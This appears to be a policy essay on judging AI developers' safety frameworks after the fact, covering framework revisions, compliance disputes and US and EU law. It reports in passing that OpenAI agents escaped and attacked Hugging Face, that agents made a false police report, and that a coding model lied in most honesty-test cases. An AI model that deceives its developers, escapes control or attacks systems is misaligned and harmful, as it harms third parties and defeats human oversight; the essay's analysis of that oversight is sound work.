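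These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. Some scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking AI-generated audio and images, partly because full marks went to companies that generate neither.

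The scorers' rate of agreement may be the more useful figure for a prudence review. Two researchers independently answered all 480 questions (30 for each company) and gave the same answer 75.6% of the time. Companies earned slightly more than half the points, so two people guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' rate was therefore roughly midway between guessing and full agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a pledge to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams."

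Safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House pledges, but often no firmer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

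No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Their grades cover only what companies promise in these documents, so a company with a low grade might still behave very carefully. A more troubling problem for anyone who wants to enforce the commitments is that a company can improve its record of compliance simply by promising less.

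### What changes between versions

A company can also promise less later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens and whether readers could tell. Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, including nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

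Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company would disclose. For each such change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies had published a changelog or an announcement for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The companies omitted 118 of them (30%) from their accounts. For another 134, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not the actual change. Under a strict standard that counts both groups, companies failed to identify 64% of the changes.

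Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, which is generous, the share falls to about 48%. The pattern also varies by company, as some of the larger revisions show:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified |
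|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Under the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened their promises but only 52% of those that strengthened them. For instance, Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, defined as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates." The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and dropped the 2x figure, but in announcing it the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reviewer could check a claim of doubling against the company's records, but would find it much harder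 to show that a model had crossed the new threshold.

Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, since changelog writers may just be proud of the new parts. The figures also depend heavily on Anthropic's model Claude, which did the first round of coding using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then individually checked 244 of the 710 decisions and a small sample of the rest. Claude repeated the coding in further runs, and Zhu settled the disagreements. No other person coded the changes independently, and Zhu had both written the rules and proposed the hypothesis.

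Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material, but their agreement on whether the company had identified a change was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over full versus partial identification, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Counting changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments lowers the strict figure to 49%. A second human coder would probably find the same general pattern but might get different percentages.

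Reviewers could avoid much of this difficulty if companies published a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it did not fully identify two of them.

### Three disputes, and the companies' answers

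Even when the text stays the same, a company and its critics may read it differently. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the consequences of that rating in a table. One column lists safeguards, including protections against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment." The neighboring column explains that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

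The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required protections, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require the protections only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, although it admitted that it lacked a robust test. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

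The critics' reading fits the text better, because the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support in the text's purpose, since autonomy is part of the only reason the table gives for worrying about misalignment at that level. But OpenAI was interpreting its own document in its own favor, and it announced that interpretation on the same day it needed it.

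The other two disputes come from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, who writes for the Midas Project and is therefore a critic too. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense only as a rate of lying.)

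Google's dispute was over a February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations still applied. After further questions, Google said it had also run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

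Google's first answer seems weak whichever underlying model it used, because the promise covers any update that materially improves performance. The second answer is better because, in the passage Gallagher quotes, Google promises to evaluate an update but doesn't mention publication. Google may therefore have kept its promise if it ran the additional tests before launch, though an outsider cannot tell whether it did.

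### Anthropic's dropped promise, and the current texts

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made the clearest promise in the industry, which was to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability and the company could not provide the matching safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026.

Anthropic gave reasons for loosening some of its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting to a capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." Zhu credits the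 company with explaining these changes at length. But, for example, the company never mentioned in its account that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

By then Anthropic also had a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy California's law on safety frameworks shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore applies to a vaguer document than the voluntary policy, which contains the detailed promises. Zhu found that the compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026 and that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the company's account of what it changed.

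OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, would address its legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that go further. The new document repeats the older framework's cybersecurity thresholds almost word for word, but on safeguards it promises "appropriate" measures tailored to the model. It also describes its levels for loss of control as mostly exploratory.

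In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed wording in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity but still referred readers to the framework's April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

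The April 2025 version had itself loosened an earlier promise. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than medium risk. Under the revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

The "Critical" level is also worded unclearly. It covers models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels." After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project's founder thought the models had reached this level, but conceded that the phrase left room for dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached it.

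At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this lets the company resume once it has written the safeguards down. OpenAI did more than that in August. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, while some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. The framework does not make clear whether this counts as halting development.

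### What prudence review would add

A simple compliance check works well when a promise is exact. If xAI's framework had no exception for coding models, its coding model's score of 71.9% broke the 50% limit, and reviewers can establish that without deciding what counts as reasonable management. But Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49%, would pass the same check. In a prudence review, reviewers could also ask whether it was sensible to release a model that lies in almost half of its test cases, and why xAI set the limit at 50%.

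A prudence review could also avoid the argument over OpenAI's table. The reviewer would ask whether it was reasonable to use GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company with the protections it had, given what OpenAI knew in early February 2026. The company's safety report contains evidence for both sides. In OpenAI's favor, the model failed every challenge in one outside test of long, multi-stage cyberattacks, and monitoring suggested a low tendency toward misaligned behavior. On the other side, the report describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy," and American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks even after tens of hours. OpenAI also acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which did not operate in real time, fell short of what it would need for a formal report on such safeguards.

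OpenAI was also inconsistent about uncertainty. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It could not properly measure autonomy either, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the protections. A reviewer would ask who made that choice and what the stronger protections would have cost. The answers might vindicate OpenAI, and they would be more informative than a ruling on what "in conjunction with" modifies.

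Prudence review could also assess the decision to weaken a promise separately. Weakening a promise can be prudent, and reviewers could judge whether it was, because an amendment to a safety framework has a date, a set of facts known at the time and some alternatives, just like a decision to continue building a reactor. Without such a review, a developer could delete a promise, release a model that would have broken it the next day, and still have a perfect record of compliance.

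Kaplan's reason for dropping the pause would deserve serious consideration, because a pause that only let a less careful company take the lead might not make the public safer. Reviewers could ask what evidence Anthropic had about how its rivals would behave, and whether it had considered a narrower change, such as keeping the pause for the most dangerous capabilities or making it depend on similar promises from others. They should also recognize that every developer can give this reason at the same time, which would let the industry collectively lower its own standard.

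Karnofsky's reason points to a real defect in if-then promises. The harsher the consequence of crossing a threshold, the more a company wants to find that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic responded by softening the consequence. Retrospective review would be a different remedy, because managers who expected someone to examine their judgment later would have a reason not to slant it. A company might then be able to keep a strict promise without biasing its own measurements.

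If reasonableness becomes the standard, however, a developer that breaks a clear promise can argue that breaking it was reasonable. In the 1967 case about TWA's subsidy, prudence was a higher standard than legality, and a review of AI developers would need to keep it that way. A broken promise could count against a company unless the company showed a good reason for breaking it, and keeping a promise would not by itself prove that the company was careful.

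### A duty that nobody accepted?

When a safety commitment is vague, someone has to decide what it requires. OpenAI, for example, promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. If only OpenAI can decide what is sufficient, it has in effect promised only to do what it thinks best. A developer might object that it agreed to follow a document, and that a reviewer who asks whether it acted reasonably is enforcing a promise it never made. This objection is not very convincing when the commitment is vague, because the reviewer has to interpret the document in order to apply it.

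American contract law deals with a similar problem. When an agreement leaves something to one side's discretion, courts generally require that side to use that discretion in good faith. The situations differ in that a contract has another party who gave something in return. The parallel still supports some outside check on how a company interprets its own words, though perhaps a milder one than a utility commission would apply, since good faith is usually easier to satisfy than reasonableness.

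The objection is stronger against reviewing amendments. Because the frameworks allow for revision, no careful reader could have thought the promises were permanent. It would also seem perverse to find Anthropic imprudent for withdrawing a promise that most of its competitors never made, and companies might respond to such a finding by promising less.

One way around this is to base the duty on the danger to other people, and to treat a promise as evidence of what care requires. If releasing a model without strong safeguards endangers strangers, it does so whether or not the developer once promised to pause. The promise shows what the developer thought necessary at the time. If the developer later changes its mind, reviewers can ask what it learned about the danger in between. Competitors that never promised to pause would face the same basic standard, although a developer's earlier statements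 would still make its own case harder to defend.

Utilities' duty to act prudently comes from the legislatures that granted their monopolies. A reviewer who declared that AI developers owed the public a prudent process for amending their commitments would be inventing a duty, but a legislature could openly create one. California has taken a small step in that direction by requiring large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework. As Zhu describes it, though, a developer can satisfy this requirement with bad reasons.

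## The laws that already judge AI developers after the fact

No law in force in December 2026 puts AI developers through a full prudence review, but several already allow someone to review a developer's past conduct. Depending on the law, the reviewer asks whether the company did what it said it would, whether it misled anyone, or whether it acted reasonably, and only the last of these is a question of prudence.

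The answers can differ for a single decision. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and then releases one without running that test. It has broken its promise, whatever its reasons. It has also misled people if it let them believe it ran the test. Whether it acted unreasonably depends on what it knew about the model and what the test would have cost. If the developer had never promised the test, the same release would break no promise and probably mislead nobody, but it could still be unreasonable.

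| Law | What a developer must do | Who enforces it, and how | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; make no misleading safety claims | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
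| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general; same amounts as New York | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
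| Federal Trade Commission Act | Avoid deceptive or unfair practices | The Commission; mostly orders, with fines for breaking them | Long in force |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | Public prosecutors, or private parties who lost money or property; court orders, restitution, and for prosecutors $2,500 per violation | Two suits over AI agents in November 2026 |
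| Negligence | Take reasonable care not to injure others | Injured people; damages | Long in force, but with few rulings on general-purpose models |

### Three states that enforce the developer's own words

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most strictly to companies with yearly revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the company's internal use of its models. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it could satisfy the law with a weak approach if it described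 that approach accurately and followed it.

A developer that departs from its own framework violates SB 53 even if it had a good reason, although a court would set the penalty according to the severity of the violation. A prudence review could find the same departure justified.

SB 53 contains a small prudence test in its ban on materially false or misleading safety statements. The ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances." Suppose a developer announces that it has completed all its required tests and later finds that one of them never ran properly. The ban would not apply if its staff had checked the results with ordinary care, but if nobody had checked, honesty alone would not be enough to exempt the announcement. A court would be judging the announcement, not the decision to release the model, and the developer could still owe a penalty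 for failing to follow its framework.

The legislators evidently had reasonable care in mind, since they wrote in the bill's opening findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's legislators later adopted nearly the same sentence, but neither state turned that finding into a duty.

California's reporting rules also leave out many near misses. A developer generally has to report an incident only if someone was hurt, if a catastrophic risk caused harm, or if a model deceived its developer to escape control in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely. If a model escaped and did $10 million of damage without hurting or deceiving anyone, the developer would not have to report it. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the state will publish yearly summaries from 2027 but will anonymize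 them.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported yet, but the attorney general's office has been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," who could narrow the gap in expertise between reviewers and companies.

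New York's law will be very similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is worded slightly more strongly, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Developers in New York will also have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

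The larger difference is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers will pay for the office, much as utilities in many states pay for the commissions that regulate them. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the office can write rules, a broad power that California did not give its own agency. The statute's examples of such rules all concern information, such as what developers must report after an incident. The office could therefore collect much of the information a prudence reviewer would need, but it probably couldn't create a duty of reasonable care by rule.

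The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, comes closest to scheduled review. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that every large developer will have to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance and internal controls. The auditor must explain each deviation from the law's requirements and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. In an earlier draft of California's SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final version left out the requirement.

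The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber describes the auditor's job in more detail. The auditor reports the developer's "rationale" for any deviation from its framework and assesses whether senior staff have real authority to carry the framework out. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the findings.

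A yearly audit would provide a regular occasion for review, as rate cases do for utilities. Auditors would have to record why a company departed from its framework, and requiring them to judge whether the reason was good would be a small addition. The law doesn't require that judgment, which may partly explain why it met so little opposition. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, and that only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it.

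### The European Union's broader duty

The EU AI Act places special obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of what those developers have promised. It presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

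A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, to define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to proceed with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

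The European Commission can act even if nobody has been injured. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently," and it takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

This is fairly close to prudence review. The Commission could ask whether a developer had done enough to reduce a risk even if the developer had kept every promise, and to find negligence it would have to make some judgment about the care the developer took. But the code lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the company still sets part of the standard. How large a part will depend on how readily the Commission, which has had the power to fine for only four months, rejects criteria that seem too loose.

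### When a broken promise becomes deception

American regulators can already punish companies for breaking voluntary promises. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this rule for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, most of which federal law did not require. An AI developer's false claim to have followed its safety framework could be deceptive under the same rule.

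The rule suits safety frameworks less well than privacy policies. A customer choosing a chatbot may care who sees the conversation, but probably hasn't read the company's threshold for biological weapons. The FTC would have to show that a safety claim mattered to customers, or persuade a court to presume it. Vague promises are also hard to prove false, and a developer that openly withdraws a promise deceives nobody, however bad its reasons. The group of AI cases the FTC announced in September 2024 concerned false claims about what products, including a service sold as a "robot lawyer," could do or earn for their buyers.

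The Act's ban on *unfair* practices is closer to prudence. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC used this ban against the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead. The judges said the test weighs the probability and size of the harm, given the company's level of security, against the cost of better security. The invented release decision uses essentially the same calculation. Since the Act covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, the FTC can in principle act before anyone is hurt.

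In a later case, the FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, to set up a reasonable data security program. Another appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because a judge could not tell from it what the company had to do. A regulator may therefore find it easier to condemn past conduct as unreasonable than to order a company to be reasonable in future. This is less of a problem for a utility commission, which usually only has to decide how much money the company may recover.

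State unfair trade laws have been used more against AI developers. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices and two under product liability law (Alger, 2026, *OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman Accused of Prioritizing Profit Over Safety*). In August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they intended "to take decisive action" over its escaped agents.

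California sued OpenAI over those agents in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants the company to pay penalties and restitution and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes all three kinds of accusation. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also in substance accuses OpenAI of imprudence, alleging that the attack was foreseeable given what the company knew when it chose to run the tests.

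A few days earlier, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), citing a series of incidents that included a false report to the Philadelphia police. They are seeking court orders rather than money. To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, which could be a serious obstacle for organizations that no AI agent has attacked.

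These suits could also extend the reach of SB 53. A business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, so a developer that ignored its framework might face a claim under both. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalties, but the law leaves remedies under other laws intact. Courts would have to decide whether this allows private plaintiffs to sue under the Unfair Competition Law when a developer doesn't follow its framework.

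### Negligence, which usually waits for harm

Negligence law is the oldest of these laws and the most direct test of whether a company acted reasonably. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with it or used its products.

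In one of their examples, which now looks prescient, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. In another example, a company releases a model without carefully checking how people could misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built alone. That case is harder because courts disagree about when a company is liable for what someone else does with its product.

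A safety framework can hurt a developer in such a case even if the developer never broke it. A company that has written that its models might help people build weapons will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think such acknowledgments will tend to support a finding that misuse was foreseeable. The framework also lists precautions the company thought it could take, and an injured person's lawyer would ask about any it dropped.

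Breaking its own safety framework hurts a developer in court, but doesn't by itself prove negligence. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company violated its own safety rules, without treating those rules as the legal standard. Otherwise a company that held itself to more than ordinary care would be easier to sue than one with no rules. SB 53 could make a broken framework much stronger evidence, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. When a company violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But a judge might hesitate to let a defendant's own document define negligence simply because a statute required the defendant to follow it.

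Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts also treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If every major competitor tests for a danger before release, a developer that skips the test will find it hard to defend that choice. Following custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm off New Jersey because its two tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. Complying with regulation is also not a complete defense unless a legislature makes it one.

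So the standard in a negligence case is very close to prudence, and most of the differences are in the procedure. Nobody can sue for damages over a reckless release unless it injures someone. The injured person then has to find out that a particular model was involved and connect the injury to something the developer did or failed to do. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI and who never learns that AI played any part.

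Cases also take years, and most settle before judgment. Other developers may not learn much even from a verdict, because juries do not usually give reasons. A utility commission, by contrast, publishes an opinion explaining what the managers should have known and done, so other companies can learn from it. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. They concluded that negligence law could fill gaps and support regulation but could not replace it.

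### Should legislators set the standard?

Two states nearly adopted a prudence rule that would have applied even if no harm had occurred. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE bill had a similar clause, which, according to BillTrack50, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A court enforcing that clause could have judged whether a release was reasonable at the time, regardless of what happened afterward.

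New York removed the clause before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The legislature agreed to align the law with California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

Hochul's complaint is the best argument for letting developers set the standard. A company that reads "unreasonable risk" in a statute can't know how a court will interpret it several years later. With a published framework, the company, its staff and the attorney general at least know what the company is supposed to do. Developers also know more than legislators about their own models, and they can revise a framework in weeks.

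However, the companies writing the standard are the ones that find it expensive to meet. Penalties for broken promises also encourage them to promise less, and Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done this in the vaguer documents they wrote for legal purposes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 under pressure from the technology industry by giving up provisions on safety and liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that one company's poor practices can spread, since its competitors then have less reason to be careful.

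In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the rules should go beyond reporting. The company had obvious reasons to look cooperative at that moment, and a large developer can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a small one. Still, its request makes it harder to argue that any firmer standard would be unworkable.

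The case for a statutory duty of reasonable care seems stronger, provided that someone other than a jury explains what it means. Legislators would only have to authorize a reviewer to ask whether a developer's decision was reasonable, not write technical rules that would soon go out of date. The reviewer's published rulings would gradually make the standard more specific, which is roughly how utility law developed. The first few developers to face review would have little guidance, but a legislature could reduce this problem by limiting early penalties or giving some credit to companies that had followed a serious framework.

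The federal government may prevent states from trying this. DWT reports that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard," and that the White House has also called for federal law to override state laws regulating AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

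How much review survived would depend on how broad Congress made the override. If it displaced only the three framework laws, attorneys general could still sue over deception, and injured people could still sue for negligence. A broader law could make compliance with a federal standard a complete defense to lawsuits, which van der Merwe and colleagues think legislators should be slow to do. Americans harmed by a model would then lose their most direct way to have a court decide whether its developer had acted reasonably, unless Congress also created a new form of review.

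## The evidence: who must prove what, and who gets to see the files

Whichever law sets the standard, a reviewer has to establish what managers knew on a particular date, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. Utility commissions have a procedure that usually gives them access to a utility's files.

### A coal inquiry in Kentucky

The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *An Investigation into the Fuel Procurement Practices of Kentucky Utilities Company* covers a case about coal that Kentucky Utilities (KU) bought for its Ghent power station under long contracts. KU recovered the cost from customers through a fuel charge. The commission questioned the prices in 1983 and eventually reviewed purchases going back ten years before that. KU had collected its fuel revenue subject to refund since November 1980, so it might have to pay money back if it lost.

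KU was suing a supplier at the time and asked the commission to delay the review so that it would not damage the lawsuit. The full investigation did not begin until 1986. In 1987 the commission chose an independent consulting firm, which worked for about a year and concluded that KU's decisions had been reasonable.

Three weeks of hearings followed in the spring of 1989. The division of the state attorney general's office that intervenes in rate cases brought two witnesses to dispute the consultants' conclusion. Industrial customers, a local government, and a man named Don Wiggins also joined the case, and Wiggins testified on his own behalf. KU brought ten witnesses, including its former president.

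One dispute concerned a coal contract that KU renegotiated in 1976. Coal from the original 1973 contract contained too much sulfur for one of the Ghent units under new environmental rules, so KU agreed to pay the same supplier $31 a ton for cleaner coal. The attorney general argued that KU could have held the supplier to the old contract and washed the coal itself for $26.52 a ton. KU's experts put that cost at $33.27 to $34.41, partly because they thought the washing equipment and land would cost at least $20 million, not $4 million. The attorney general's estimate implied that KU had overpaid by $4.48 a ton, or about $4 million a year on the roughly 900,000 tons it needed, while the experts' estimates implied that it had saved $2.27 to $3.41 a ton.

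The attorney general also attacked KU's search for suppliers in 1972, noting that another utility, American Electric Power, had invited bids from 340 suppliers that year. KU replied that American Electric Power was a far larger company. The commission conceded that KU's methods had been "very informal" and compared poorly with the industry's practice in the late 1980s, but it judged them by the practice of the early 1970s. It added that the attorney general had not shown that enough cleaner coal was on the market in 1973. The commission found no evidence strong enough to overcome the presumption that KU had been prudent.

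### Who loses when the evidence is balanced

The presumption matters most in disputes like the one over coal washing. Nobody had built the washing plant, so the commission was comparing two estimates of something that never happened. If the commission could not choose between them, KU won. If KU had been required to prove its case, the same evidence could have cost it several years of overpayments.

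Under the procedure that Burns and colleagues recommend, a challenger must first offer substantive evidence that creates "a serious doubt" about a utility's decision. Rate cases would be endless if the utility had to begin by proving that each of its costs was prudent. The commission's staff then reconstruct the decision in a factual inquiry, which can be slow and expensive. Witnesses must give facts about what managers knew, not merely opinions. FERC follows this approach, and once a challenger has raised serious doubt, the utility must prove that the cost was prudent.

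Kentucky's version favored the company more. The consultants presumed that KU was prudent unless they found mismanagement, negligence or bad faith, and no party objected. The commission still applied the presumption in its final order, after hearing all the evidence.

Other states are stricter. California's commission generally requires a utility to prove that it acted reasonably, with no presumption in its favor. For wildfire costs, however, the commission now presumes that a utility with a valid wildfire safety certificate acted reasonably. In 2013 Missouri's highest court refused to presume that Atmos, a gas company, had acted prudently in buying gas from an affiliate. A company buying from an affiliate has less reason to look for a good price, which weakens the usual assumption that its managers acted prudently.

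### Why a utility opens its files

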